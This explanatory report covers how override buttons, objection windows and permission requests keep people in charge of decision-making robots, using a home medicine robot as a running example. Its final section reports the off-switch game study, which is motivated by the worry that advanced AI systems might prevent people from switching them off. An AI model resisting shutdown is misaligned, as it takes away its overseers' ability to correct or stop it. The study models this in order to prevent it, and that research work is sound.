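# Human override and permission requests for robots that make decisions, and how they affect user acceptance

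## Robots that make decisions, and three ways to keep a person in charge

Human override and permission requests are two ways of keeping a person in charge of a robot that chooses some of its own actions. An override lets a person stop, change, reverse or take over what the robot has chosen to do. With a permission request, the robot asks a person before a task and does not act until they agree. A third design lets the user set how often the robot must check with them. Researchers in human-robot interaction want to know whether people will use robots built in these ways, and how much the person in charge really controls.

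Research papers on robots often use the word "autonomy" without defining it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, read 500 papers that had the word or a related one in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no definition given or implied. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that robots running on large language models ranged from fully remote-controlled to fully independent. Human checks were common even under remote control, where an experimenter might approve each generated reply before the robot spoke it.

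### Where the decision sits

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out more exact terms in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

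Suppose a home robot looks after a woman who should take one blood-pressure tablet every morning. This example is invented, but *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presented participants with a similar case, in which a robot fetches medicine from the kitchen for someone recovering from surgery. In the information-gathering stage, the robot's camera shows at nine o'clock that the lid of the pill box is still shut. In the analysis stage, the robot infers from the shut lid and the hour that the woman has missed a dose. In the selection stage, it chooses whether to fetch the tablet, remind her, phone her daughter or leave her alone. If it chooses to fetch the tablet, the action stage consists of driving to the kitchen, gripping the box and bringing it back.

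Decision-making power is the authority to select an action rather than only carry out one that a person selected, and it belongs to the third stage. A robot could handle the other three stages without help and still lack this power. It would report the missed tablet and wait for an order. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* draws on a related distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. Many machines are highly self-sufficient but have hardly any self-directedness.

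An error in one stage can affect the next. Suppose the owner has already taken today's tablet from a spare strip in her handbag, but the robot concludes that she missed it. If it offers to fetch "the tablet you missed", she makes the final choice based on false information. She might agree and take a second dose, which nobody can undo. So a person can fully control the selection stage and still depend on the robot for the options she chooses between.

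In 2014, Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed the best-known framework made specifically for robots. They describe autonomy as a robot's ability to sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a task-specific goal "without external control". In the wording that Kim and colleagues quote, the goal may be one the robot was given or one it created. This leaves a gap for this report, because a robot that fetches the tablet on command and one that decides on its own to fetch it could both count as highly autonomous, although only the second has made the decision. Their advice that designers weigh a task's complexity and risk before deciding how much autonomy to give the robot is more useful here.

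### The ten-level scale

Most discussions of who decides go back to a list that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The survey page *Autonomy* gives it in plain wording. At level 1 the person does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion, and the person remains free to do something else. The levels that matter most for override and permission come after that:

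- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
- Level 8: the computer acts, and informs the person afterwards only if asked.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

(Level 7 is like level 8 except that the computer always reports afterwards. At level 9 it reports only if it decides to.)

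At level 5 the robot acts only if its owner agrees, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs between these approaches. Requiring explicit agreement helps the user stay aware of the robot and in control of it, but she and the robot have to communicate more. Going ahead unless she objects demands less of her, but she may come to feel that the robot is taking over.

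A single rating on this scale averages over a whole job, as Miller and Parasuraman pointed out in work that *Autonomy* cites, so the levels make better sense when applied to each subtask. The tablet robot might navigate the hallway at level 10, since approving every turn would be tedious, and handle medicine at level 5. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies the ten levels to the decision and action stages rather than to the whole robot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in medical care, adds that a single autonomy label can hide who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. In a hospital, four different people might hold these roles.

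### Three designs and one missed tablet

The table places the designs on the scale. In an objection window, the robot announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects. This design has its own row because people easily confuse it with asking permission.

| Design | Place on the scale | What the robot does about the tablet | If the owner is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and override | Roughly 6 to 8 | Sets off for the kitchen and shows this on her phone; she can stop it, send it back or steer it herself | It brings the tablet |
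| Permission request | 5 | Asks whether to fetch the tablet, and waits | The tablet stays in the kitchen |
| Objection window | 6 | Announces that it will go in thirty seconds | It brings the tablet |
| User's setting for how often to check | Wherever she puts it | Asks, because she chose "ask first" for medicine and "just do it" for vacuuming | The tablet stays in the kitchen |

Monitoring and override fits the scale only roughly because no level covers stopping an action halfway. Level 6 allows a veto before the robot starts, and levels 7 and 8 concern what the person is told after it finishes. An owner watching the robot roll towards the kitchen falls between them. How useful her override is depends on when she learns what the robot is doing. She can call it back if she finds out while it is still in the hallway. If she has to ask afterwards, as at level 8, she can have the box returned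 to the cupboard but can't undo taking a tablet she has already swallowed.

The user's setting, or reassurance level, is a way to move between levels of autonomy rather than a level itself. It is a form of what engineers call adjustable autonomy, which covers any arrangement in which someone or something can raise or lower the robot's freedom to act alone during use. The user doesn't have to be the one who makes the change. In one definition that Kim and colleagues quote, the robot itself chooses to reduce its autonomy and hand the decision to somebody else. Users who change the setting themselves are in a different position from users whose robot changes it for them, even if the resulting level is the same.

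No position on the scale is best for everybody. The workers interviewed for the 2026 study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* expected robots to have limited autonomy, but other groups with other tasks may well differ.

### What the studies measure

Whether a design "works" depends on the outcome a researcher picks, and four outcomes come up again and again.

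Acceptance is willingness to use the robot. Researchers can ask about it directly, with an item such as "I would use this robot at home if I had one", have people rank several designs, or leave the robot in people's homes and count how often they use it. These methods measure different things. People can easily say yes to a description, and someone who likes a robot at first may stop using it within a few months.

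Perceived control is how much a person feels able to determine what the robot does and what happens as a result, whether or not they actually can. A questionnaire item for it might read "I can get the robot to do what I want." Someone with a disconnected stop button would probably still agree with that item if they didn't know the button was disconnected.

Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its consequences, such as "When the robot brought the tablet, it was my doing." People can perceive control without feeling agency, roughly as a bus passenger sitting next to an emergency brake can stop the bus but does not feel that she is driving it. Yang and colleagues measured sense of agency by averaging the answers to six questions, on control, intention, predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility. Other researchers measure it indirectly.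 In a method called intentional binding, people estimate the time between an action and its effect, and they tend to judge the gap shorter when the action was voluntary. Yang and colleagues mention recent doubts about whether such indirect measures predict anything about users' experience.

Trust means expecting the robot to do its job properly and do no harm, and being somewhat willing to depend on it. A questionnaire item on trust might be "I can rely on the robot to bring the right medicine."

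Perceived control, trust, acceptance and sense of agency can differ for the same robot, so a result about one may not hold for another. If the tablet robot asks permission, its owner may feel entirely in control but grow so tired of the questions that she switches it off. Or she may let it act alone for years and never think about who is deciding. Trust can even reduce control in practice, since an owner who trusts the robot completely has little reason to watch it and so will rarely use the override. Sense of agency can also differ from control. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that deciding to buy a robot would itself raise their sense of agency, because it made them responsible for the machine even when it acted alone or under a stranger's remote control.

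The measures do overlap, because Yang and colleagues' agency score includes a question about control. A design that increases perceived control will tend to raise the agency score partly because of that question. Results reported as "agency" may therefore reflect a good deal of perceived control, so it helps to check which questions each study asked before comparing results.

Autonomy can be as hard to define as its effects. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more robot autonomy led to more trust and another in which it led to less. They think both can be right because the first seems to have measured autonomy by how much people intervened and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities.

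### Can a robot act alone and its user stay in control?

The ten levels form a single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the case and describes two ways a design can fail. Over-automation is a lot of automation with little human control, while over-control is a lot of human control with little automation, as when the owner has to steer the robot to the kitchen by joystick every morning.

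This is a design recommendation, and adding a second axis does not prove that a good robot with the favoured combination exists. Kim and colleagues divide autonomy into six forms. Operational autonomy is how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs, and three quarters of the papers that defined autonomy meant this form. Intentional autonomy is how far the robot pursues a goal it has some internal knowledge of. Shared autonomy is how far the person and the robot are both involved on purpose. Cognitive autonomy covers the robot's reasoning, and physical autonomy covers its movement or energy supply. Non-deterministic autonomy is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody has specified before it starts.

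In this scheme, human and robot involvement don't have to add up to a fixed total. Both can be high, as in a drone swarm where the operator and the drones are all busy, or both can be low, as with a robot that wanders at random with no operator or goal.

The sixth form matters most for the tablet. A person can exercise control before the robot acts as well as during the action. Suppose the owner writes a rule that if the pill box is still shut at nine, the robot should bring it to her with a glass of water. The next morning, the robot goes to the kitchen without asking anyone. She chose that action the day before. If the manufacturer had installed the same rule, the robot would behave the same way and get the same rating on the ten-level scale, but the company would have chosen the action for her. People kept much of their sense of agency when Yang and colleagues asked them to imagine a robot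 they had programmed themselves.

How much control users keep by writing a robot's instructions depends on how much those instructions settle. "Bring the box at nine if it is shut" settles nearly everything, while "look after my medicines" is also written by the user but leaves almost every choice to the robot. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody has a clear way to measure this difference. They consider counting the "if" statements in the program but find that unsatisfying. Even a precise rule covers only what its author foresaw. Suppose a doctor tells the owner one morning to skip her tablet before a procedure. At nine the robot brings it anyway, following an instruction she no longer wants followed. Her rule lets the robot act alone on most days with little loss of control, but she needs a way to stop it on a day like this.

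## Watching a robot and overriding it

An override prevents harm only if several steps happen in time. The robot must show what it is doing or about to do. The person must notice that something is wrong, decide to step in, and give a command. The robot must then reach a safe state. A big red button helps only with giving the command.

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) timed how quickly people stopped a robot that was making a mistake. The 33 participants stood across a table from a humanoid robot, told it which object to put on which plate, and said "stop" if it got this wrong. The researchers made it pick up the wrong object in some trials and use the wrong plate in others. When it went for the wrong object, people said "stop" an average of 5.5 seconds after it began its action. The fastest took less than 2.5 seconds and the slowest nearly 13. In another version,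 the eyes on the robot's screen also showed a small reflection of whatever it was looking at, and the average fell to 4.7 seconds.

People could have saved far more time than that by acting on the robot's eyes. In the wrong-plate trials, the robot looked at the plate well before its arm moved there, and a few people stopped it about ten seconds earlier than people usually did without the reflections. Most people seemed to notice the look but waited for the arm to confirm it. That was reasonable, since a robot might look at a plate it isn't about to use. But it means people may not give a command early even when the robot shows its intention early.

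People also wait because robots sometimes recover without help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot that explored an area held back until they saw a clear sign of trouble, such as the robot standing still. One participant with some experience gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. Waiting does little harm when a robot is exploring an empty area, but it could use up all the time available when a robot is carrying medicine.

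### The time condition

An override prevents harm only if

noticing time + deciding time + commanding time + stopping time < time until harm.

Stopping time runs from when the robot begins the wrong action until it reaches a safe state, which isn't always when it stops moving.

Suppose the tablet robot also looks after the owner's husband, who has a poor memory and swallows whatever it hands him. One morning it starts reaching for her blood-pressure tablets instead of his vitamins, and he will have one in his mouth in 50 seconds. The times in the table are invented, but the first three for the watching owner add up to the 5.5 seconds that Krüger and colleagues measured.

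| Step | Owner watching in the kitchen | Owner in another room |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 s, when she sees the arm reach for the wrong box | 35 s, when she finally looks at her buzzing phone |
| Deciding | 1 s | 10 s, because she has to make out the label in a photo |
| Commanding | 0.5 s, to say "stop" | 5 s, to unlock the phone and press the button |
| Stopping | 2 s | 3 s, including the network delay |
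| Total | 7.5 s | 53 s |
| Result | Stops the robot with 42.5 s to spare | Stops it 3 s too late |

When the owner is in the other room, she fails to stop the robot in time even though she makes no mistake. A robot that stopped faster would save her three seconds at most, while a louder alert and a readable photo might save twenty. The designer could also give her more time before harm occurs, for instance by having the robot wait half a minute at the husband's door, but he would then wait that much longer for every correct tablet too.

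Average reaction times can make an override look safer than it is. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. Customers reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, taking 18.8 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few people must have taken far longer than the rest. The study also timed the first visible reaction, which was often a smile or a lean forward rather than an attempt to step in. If an error caused harm after 20 seconds, a designer who looked only at the average would think people had just enough time, but the slowest would react far too late.

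Some accidents happen too quickly for a person to stop, so the robot has to prevent them itself. If the arm had knocked over a glass two seconds into its reach, even the fastest participant in *Mirror Eyes* would have spoken too late. The coffee robot used a camera to detect hands in its workspace. When it detected one, the arm paused, a loudspeaker warned the customer, and the arm resumed once the hand was gone.

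### Stop, pause, veto, redirect, take over, undo

"Override" covers several commands that have different effects on the robot:

- An emergency stop halts all motion as fast as possible, usually by cutting power to the motors, and the robot stays off until someone resets it. The law requires a stop function on some machines.
- A pause freezes the task so that the robot can continue later from the same point.
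- A veto cancels an action before it starts, which is a power some older adults want over a robot in their home.
- Redirection changes the goal or the next step while the robot keeps working, as when the owner says "the other box".
- In a takeover, the person steers the robot directly, for example with a joystick.
- Undoing comes afterwards and reverses the result, as when the robot puts the box back in the cupboard.

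Stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose someone hits the emergency stop while a robot is helping its owner out of her armchair. If the motors lose power and the arms go limp, she falls. If brakes lock the arms instead, she is stuck half standing on bent knees. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil is also dangerous if it freezes in the middle of the kitchen or lets go of the pan. In both cases the robot has to keep moving to reach a safe state, with the owner back in her chair or the pan on a cold hob. The stopping time is the time it takes to reach that state.

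Designers therefore need to work out a safe state for each task in advance, because nobody shouting "stop" has time to explain what they mean. When the robot in *Mirror Eyes* heard the word, it put down whatever it was holding and then stopped. This is a good rule for a robot holding a ketchup bottle, but a robot holding up a person would need a different one.

Taking over a robot causes trouble when the person hands control back. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe a robot arm they built for maintenance jobs of the kind astronauts do. A person could take over at any level of the task, but they warned that the robot has no record of what changed while the person was in control. Someone might forget to secure a fastener, or leave a tool at a slightly different angle. Their robot therefore used its cameras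 to locate an object again if its last sighting was old or an operation had failed. Likewise, if the owner of the tablet robot steers it to the kitchen, takes her tablet there and hands back control, the robot must check the box again or it may bring her a second dose.

An override also requires that the robot obey it. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis can reject suggestions from remote staff, so the staff can't overrule a car this way. Limiting them to advice may well be safer when they are watching over a network with a delay.

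If people can undo what a robot does, nobody needs to watch it. This suits robots that act without instructions while people are out or busy. Patel and Chernova (2026) study such robots in *Robots That Take Initiative*. They compare life with the robot to life without it, and count the effort of undoing and redoing its mistakes against it. They tested earlier methods on a language model simulating a person who adapted to what the robot did, and some of the methods made more work than they saved. For example, a robot that puts away the flour while someone is baking could be worse than no robot. Because the test didn't use real people, the size of the effect in a home is uncertain. Undoing also doesn't help once someone has swallowed a tablet, so in that case the owner has to meet the time condition.

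### A button that only means "something went wrong"

Redirecting a robot normally takes more effort than stopping it, because the person has to explain what it should do instead. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, tried to remove the need for that explanation. Their robot waiter took orders and brought items to customers in a mock restaurant, with a language model choosing its actions one at a time. If something went wrong, the customer pressed a single button on a tablet, which signalled only that the robot had failed. The language model then used the order and the list of actions so far to infer the likely mistake and make a new plan. For example, if the robot had picked up the wrong drink, it would go back and look for the right one.

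Without the button, the robot completed 21 of 38 tasks, or 55%. With it, the robot completed 43 of 50, or 86%, in front of a different group of customers. Only eight of those 43 successes came from someone pressing the button. If those eight had failed, the robot would still have completed 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%, so about half of the improvement must have come from something else, such as easier orders, clearer speech or luck.

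Fifteen of the 50 tasks went wrong at some point. Customers pressed the button in eight of them, and the robot replanned and recovered every time. In the other seven, nobody pressed it. Some customers didn't notice the mistake, and some, especially young children, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. In this small sample, the weak point was getting people to press the button. These customers were at an event where they watched the robot closely, and Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer failures in ordinary use.

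Customers who had the button gave better ratings on a five-point scale. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 2.2 with the button and 3.1 without it, and the score for unexpected behaviour was 2.5 with it and 3.0 without. Since hardly anyone pressed the button, the researchers suggest that having a way to correct the robot is reassuring in itself. They may be right, as customers without a button strongly wished they could give more instructions or point out failures (4.5 out of 5). But customers with the button also saw fewer uncorrected mistakes, which would calm most people. With 36 questionnaires from each group and different people in each, the study can't separate the two explanations. A fairer test would give some customers a button and others none, and compare only the visits in which the robot made no mistakes.

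### Showing people what the robot is about to do

If noticing is the weak point, a better display might help. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with shared control, in which a person and a robot steer the same arm at the same time. The person pushes a joystick, the robot guesses which object they want, and the software blends the two commands:

motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command.

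α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. At α = 0.8, the person's push counts for only a fifth of the motion. This helps when the guess is right. When the robot is confident and wrong, the person has little influence when they most need it, and they have to keep pushing until the guess changes. They can correct the guess sooner if they can see it.

The 25 participants, mostly young adults from a university campus, steered the arm in six ways: with no assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus one of four kinds of feedback. A simple visual display drew a box around the object the robot had guessed. A detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each. A simple spoken version named the new object whenever the guess changed, and a detailed one read out the confidence scores. Everyone used each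 version to put bottles and condiments on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table.

With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's real target more of the time than with no display. The guess also changed less often, which the researchers treat as a sign that people had to make fewer corrections. They found no significant difference between the four, so a box around one object was enough to get the practical benefit, and confidence scores added no measurable improvement.

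The ratings were less uniform. Trust rose significantly only with the simple visual display in the sorting task, from 4.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. With the same display on the shelves, it rose from 4.4 to 5.3, but this wasn't significant. When participants chose a favourite, 52% picked the detailed visual display for the shelves. For the cluttered table, only 16% picked the detailed display and 48% preferred the simple one. Hardly anyone wanted to hear confidence scores read aloud, and one participant found that they made it impossible to concentrate on the task.

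These results are encouraging for an owner who is already looking at the robot. They are much weaker evidence about an owner in another room, because every participant had a hand on the joystick throughout. The study also did not include people with motor impairments, who have the most to gain from an arm like this.

### Why people stop watching

Keeping a person involved is harder when the robot does most of the work. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and know it best from aircraft and industrial plants. Someone who only monitors an automatic system gradually becomes worse at stepping in, for three connected reasons.

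When people watch a robot work, their attention is the first thing to lapse. Three of the seven people who came back to the coffee robot began to pay less attention, walking away while it worked or looking at their phones. This was understandable, since the robot usually delivered the coffee in the end. But an error that nobody catches can lead to others. In one case the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. A customer who looked up only at the end would have known that something was wrong without knowing what had happened.

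That customer has also lost track of the robot's state, and people who don't know what a robot is doing can make things worse by trying to help. Some of the coffee robot's errors began this way. The robot couldn't recognise what customers had done to assist it, and the customers didn't realise they had made a mistake. A record of recent steps would make it easier for people to catch up. The space-maintenance robot had a checklist that did this, marking each step as pending, running, successful or failed and naming whoever was responsible for it.

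The third loss is skill. A more reliable robot gives its owner less practice at steering it, and leaves her only the cases it can't handle. Suppose she steers it by joystick several times in the first week, while it learns the flat. A year later, it gets stuck in a doorway with a pan in its hand, and she hasn't used the joystick for months. None of the robot experiments above measured this loss. Krüger and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes and Belsare and colleagues' about 75, which is far too short for anyone to lose the skill.

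Alerts are an alternative to constant watching. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a walking robot while also checking the labels on its photographs, and in some sessions alerts prompted them to decide whether it needed help. Alerts free the person to do something else, though each one is an interruption. They also depend on the robot detecting its own trouble. A robot can usually detect that it is stuck, but a waiter robot that has misheard "tea" as "pea" has nothing to trigger an alert.

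### How many robots can one person supervise?

In a care home or a delivery company, one person may look after a whole group of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for how many a person can handle at once:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot each time. If a medicine robot works for ten minutes between interventions and a nurse needs two minutes for each, the nurse can keep five robots going. This number of robots is called the fan-out. A car driver interacts with the car for as long as it moves, so the two times are about equal and the fan-out is one.

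Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time raced each other for prize money, each with 18 robots available. On average, a person kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Better robots and easier surroundings both increase the fan-out, as the formula predicts.

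Interaction time isn't fixed, however. It includes checking all the robots, choosing one, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Checking and remembering take longer as the group grows, so a calculation based on one robot tends to overestimate how many robots a person can manage. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found in three experiments that older fan-out models were too optimistic. They did not separate what the robots could do from how people chose to spend their attention.

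Recent robots need much less help. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that a delivery company in Seoul has cut remote interventions per delivery to about an eighth of the original figure in two years. One operator used to supervise two or three robots and now supervises more than twenty. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, each operator still steps in about as often, because they supervise about eight times as many robots and each needs about an eighth of the help. The operators therefore stay in practice, while the owner of a single home robot would have less and less to do as the robot improved.

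Waymo has an even higher ratio of vehicles to remote staff. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. These staff advise the cars, so the ratio isn't a fan-out for override. Outsiders also can't easily work out how hard the job is. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

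Even an accurate fan-out does not account for the time condition. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning a task with a brush worked for 1,030 seconds and needed 23 seconds of human help. By Olsen and Wood's formula, one person could look after about 45 such robots. The researchers considered only ten, which would keep the operator busy 22% of the time, and they warned that this average does not limit how many alerts might arrive together. If the alerts came at random, about one in five would arrive while the operator was already helping another robot.

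A short wait hardly matters for a robot with a brush. But if the robot is 50 seconds from giving the husband the wrong tablet, a 23-second queue would use up nearly half of that time before anyone looked at the problem. *Reverse to Advance* proposes pausing each robot that is waiting for help while the others carry on. Pausing would work for the tablet, which can sit on a tray for as long as necessary, but not for a robot helping someone who is halfway out of a chair.

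## Asking permission before each task

An override only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. A permission request removes that time limit, because the robot does nothing until a person agrees. But someone has to stop and answer every time, including the many times when the robot's plan is fine.

### What goes into a request

Suppose the owner's husband now takes his own tablet every morning. He still swallows whatever the robot hands him, so the robot asks the owner first: "His pill box is still shut, so he has probably missed his tablet. Shall I give him one? If he has already had it, a second could make him ill. I can leave the box on the table for you instead."

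This request gives the action, the reason for it, what could go wrong and an alternative. The reason may matter most, because she can check it. If she gave him a tablet from a spare strip at eight o'clock, she knows why the robot is wrong. "Shall I take him his tablet?" would be quicker to read, but she might say yes without finding out that the robot was relying on the lid.

The robot also needs a rule for when to ask. The simplest is a list of tasks that require permission, such as anything to do with medicine. Alternatively, the robot can ask when it is uncertain, as in KnowNo, a system that Ren and colleagues presented in 2023. According to Terashima and colleagues, KnowNo generated several possible actions and kept a set that would contain the right one with a chosen level of confidence. The robot carried out the action if the set held only one, and asked a person for help if it held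 several.

A robot that asks permission only when it is unsure can still be confident and wrong, like the waiter robot that misheard "tea" as "pea". A list of tasks that always need permission, such as giving medicine, covers those cases because the robot asks however certain it is.

It can also be difficult to choose whom the robot should ask. The couple's daughter may have a say in her father's care and always answer her phone, but she doesn't know what he took at eight. He is the person nearest the robot, but his poor memory makes his answer unreliable.

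A "yes" should be limited in time and scope. Suppose the owner agrees at nine that the robot may give her husband his tablet, but it gets stuck behind a chair until ten. She may have given him the tablet herself by then, so the robot should ask again. Her yes also shouldn't cover opening a new packet with a different dose. If she answers "yes, every morning", she has changed a setting for how often the robot must check with her.

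### When nobody answers

If the user doesn't respond, a robot that has requested permission does not act, while a robot that has offered an objection window goes ahead. The difference can be hard to notice because the robot may use nearly the same words in both cases.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) is a mathematical model in which asking permission is more like giving the person a chance to object. The robot chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the robot or oversee it. The choices are simultaneous because people can't always monitor every decision in real time. The person can change what happens only if the robot asks and she has chosen to oversee it. If she has chosen to trust it, the planned action goes ahead even when the robot asks, so someone who isn't paying attention has in effect agreed. The same is true in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight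 Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), which keeps these choices but gives each side information that the other lacks.

If a robot asks permission and nobody answers, the person who needed the task goes without it. A robot that gives people an objection window instead will act if nobody answers, which could hurt someone if the action is wrong. In the tablet example, the husband bears both risks, although the robot asked his wife.

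Three quantities determine which cost is larger. Let p be the chance that the planned action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and B the benefit of a right one. If nobody answers, the average losses are:

permission request: (1 − p) × B

objection window: p × L

Suppose the husband has already had his tablet on one morning in fifty, so p = 0.02. A second dose would cause the couple 600 minutes of dizziness, phone calls and worry, while a tablet on time saves them 40 minutes of trouble. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) If nobody answers, a permission request loses the couple about 39 minutes on average and an objection window loses them 12. The robot should therefore treat silence as a yes, though this may seem reckless for medicine. If a second dose meant four days in hospital, or roughly 6,000 minutes, the objection window would lose them 120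 minutes on average, and the robot should treat silence as a no.

The robot could also do only the harmless part of the task, putting the closed box beside the owner and waiting for her answer. That saves time if she answers, and little effort is wasted if she never does.

A robot that proceeds unless someone objects has to give people enough time to respond. The owner in another room took 50 seconds to respond to her phone, so a 30-second window would have closed too early, and the robot would have treated her silence as agreement.

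### When asking pays

If someone does answer, two more quantities matter. Let q be the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and c the interruption cost. Asking prevents an average loss of p × q × L, so a first version of the rule is to ask when

p × q × L > c.

This leaves out the good plans that people refuse by mistake, perhaps because they misread the question. If r is the chance that someone refuses a good plan, the full rule is to ask when

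p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × B.

The table applies it to the husband's tablet and to watering the plants. Losses, benefits and costs are in minutes.

| | Taking him the tablet | Watering the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the plan is wrong (p) | 0.02 | 0.05, because she has already watered them |
| Chance she catches it (q) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Loss if it goes ahead (L) | 600 | 10, to mop up |
| Interruption cost (c) | 1 | 1 |
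| Chance she refuses a good plan (r) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Benefit of a good plan (B) | 40 | 3 |
| Average loss prevented by asking | 9.6 | 0.45 |
| Average cost of asking | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Result | Ask | Water them without asking |

The robot is more likely to be wrong about the plants, but it should ask about the tablet because that task is more critical. If the owner had an orchid that she valued at 200 minutes and that overwatering would kill, asking would prevent an average loss of 9 minutes, so the robot should ask about the orchid too.

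The rule depends heavily on the estimate of p. If an overconfident robot puts p for the tablet at 0.001 instead of 0.02, it calculates that a question would prevent a loss of only half a minute, and it hands over the tablet without asking. For medicine, a designer would do better to take p from records of past mistakes than from the robot's confidence.

### Approving by habit

The owner's chance of catching an error probably won't stay at 0.8. If the robot asks about the tablet every morning, "yes" is the right answer on about 358 days of the year. If it also asks twenty questions a day about plants, curtains and vacuuming, the seven requests she should refuse are mixed in with more than 7,000 others. She could easily start tapping "yes" without reading. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* warns that excessive or badly timed requests can lead to alert fatigue, citing research on security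 operations centres, where staff monitor computer systems for attacks.

With the other numbers unchanged, asking about the tablet takes more time than it saves when q is below about 0.25. At q = 0.2, asking takes 3.0 minutes and prevents an average loss of 2.4 minutes.

But the other numbers would change too, because someone who approves everything spends only a few seconds on each request and never refuses a good plan. With c = 0.1 and r = 0, under the rule, the robot should still ask even at q = 0.05, when 19 out of 20 errors get through. This is technically right, since a question that takes almost no time is worth asking even if it rarely catches an error. But the remaining risk is then 11.4 minutes a morning, compared with 12 if the robot never asked and 2.4 when she was reading the requests. Her approval is then a very poor safeguard, whether or not it makes her responsible for what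 happens.

Unnecessary questions therefore do more harm than just taking up time. If the questions about plants and curtains lower q for the tablet from 0.8 to 0.2, they add an average loss of 7.2 minutes every morning, which outweighs the benefit of asking about curtains. A designer would have to measure how quickly q falls in a real home, for example by occasionally including a harmless request that the user should refuse.

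The robot could also ask something that she can't answer by reflex, such as "When did he last have a tablet?" People may not welcome this. In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered a robot's questions online about which object it should look for. All 20 preferred tapping yes, no or "don't know" to typing an answer, but each person got 13 questions with buttons and 27 that needed typing, so they may partly have preferred having fewer questions. It is also easier to tap a button without thinking, which matters more for medicine than for finding a cabinet.

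A robot can ask fewer questions if it chooses them well. Kwon and colleagues designed a robot that first collects several objects that might be the right one, then asks about a feature that only some of them have, so that one answer can rule out several. In one set of simulated homes, with an AI model playing the user, it found the right object in 24% of searches and asked an average of 2.2 questions. A version that asked an open question about each possible object asked more questions, 4.1 on average, but succeeded in only 18% of searches. Neither success rate is high enough for a real home.

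### The off-switch game

A designer can use the asking rule to decide when a robot should ask permission, but a robot that works out for itself which action is best might reach a different answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when such a robot would choose to leave the decision to a person. They worried that advanced AI systems might prevent people from switching them off, since a machine that is off can't achieve its goal.

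In one model, a robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The last option is a permission request, which the person answers by letting the robot go ahead or switching it off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what she wants. Let U be the value of the action to her, which is negative if the action would harm her. Acting gives U and switching off gives 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision therefore gives U in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is never worse than acting without asking or switching off. It is better than both if the robot assigns some probability to each case.

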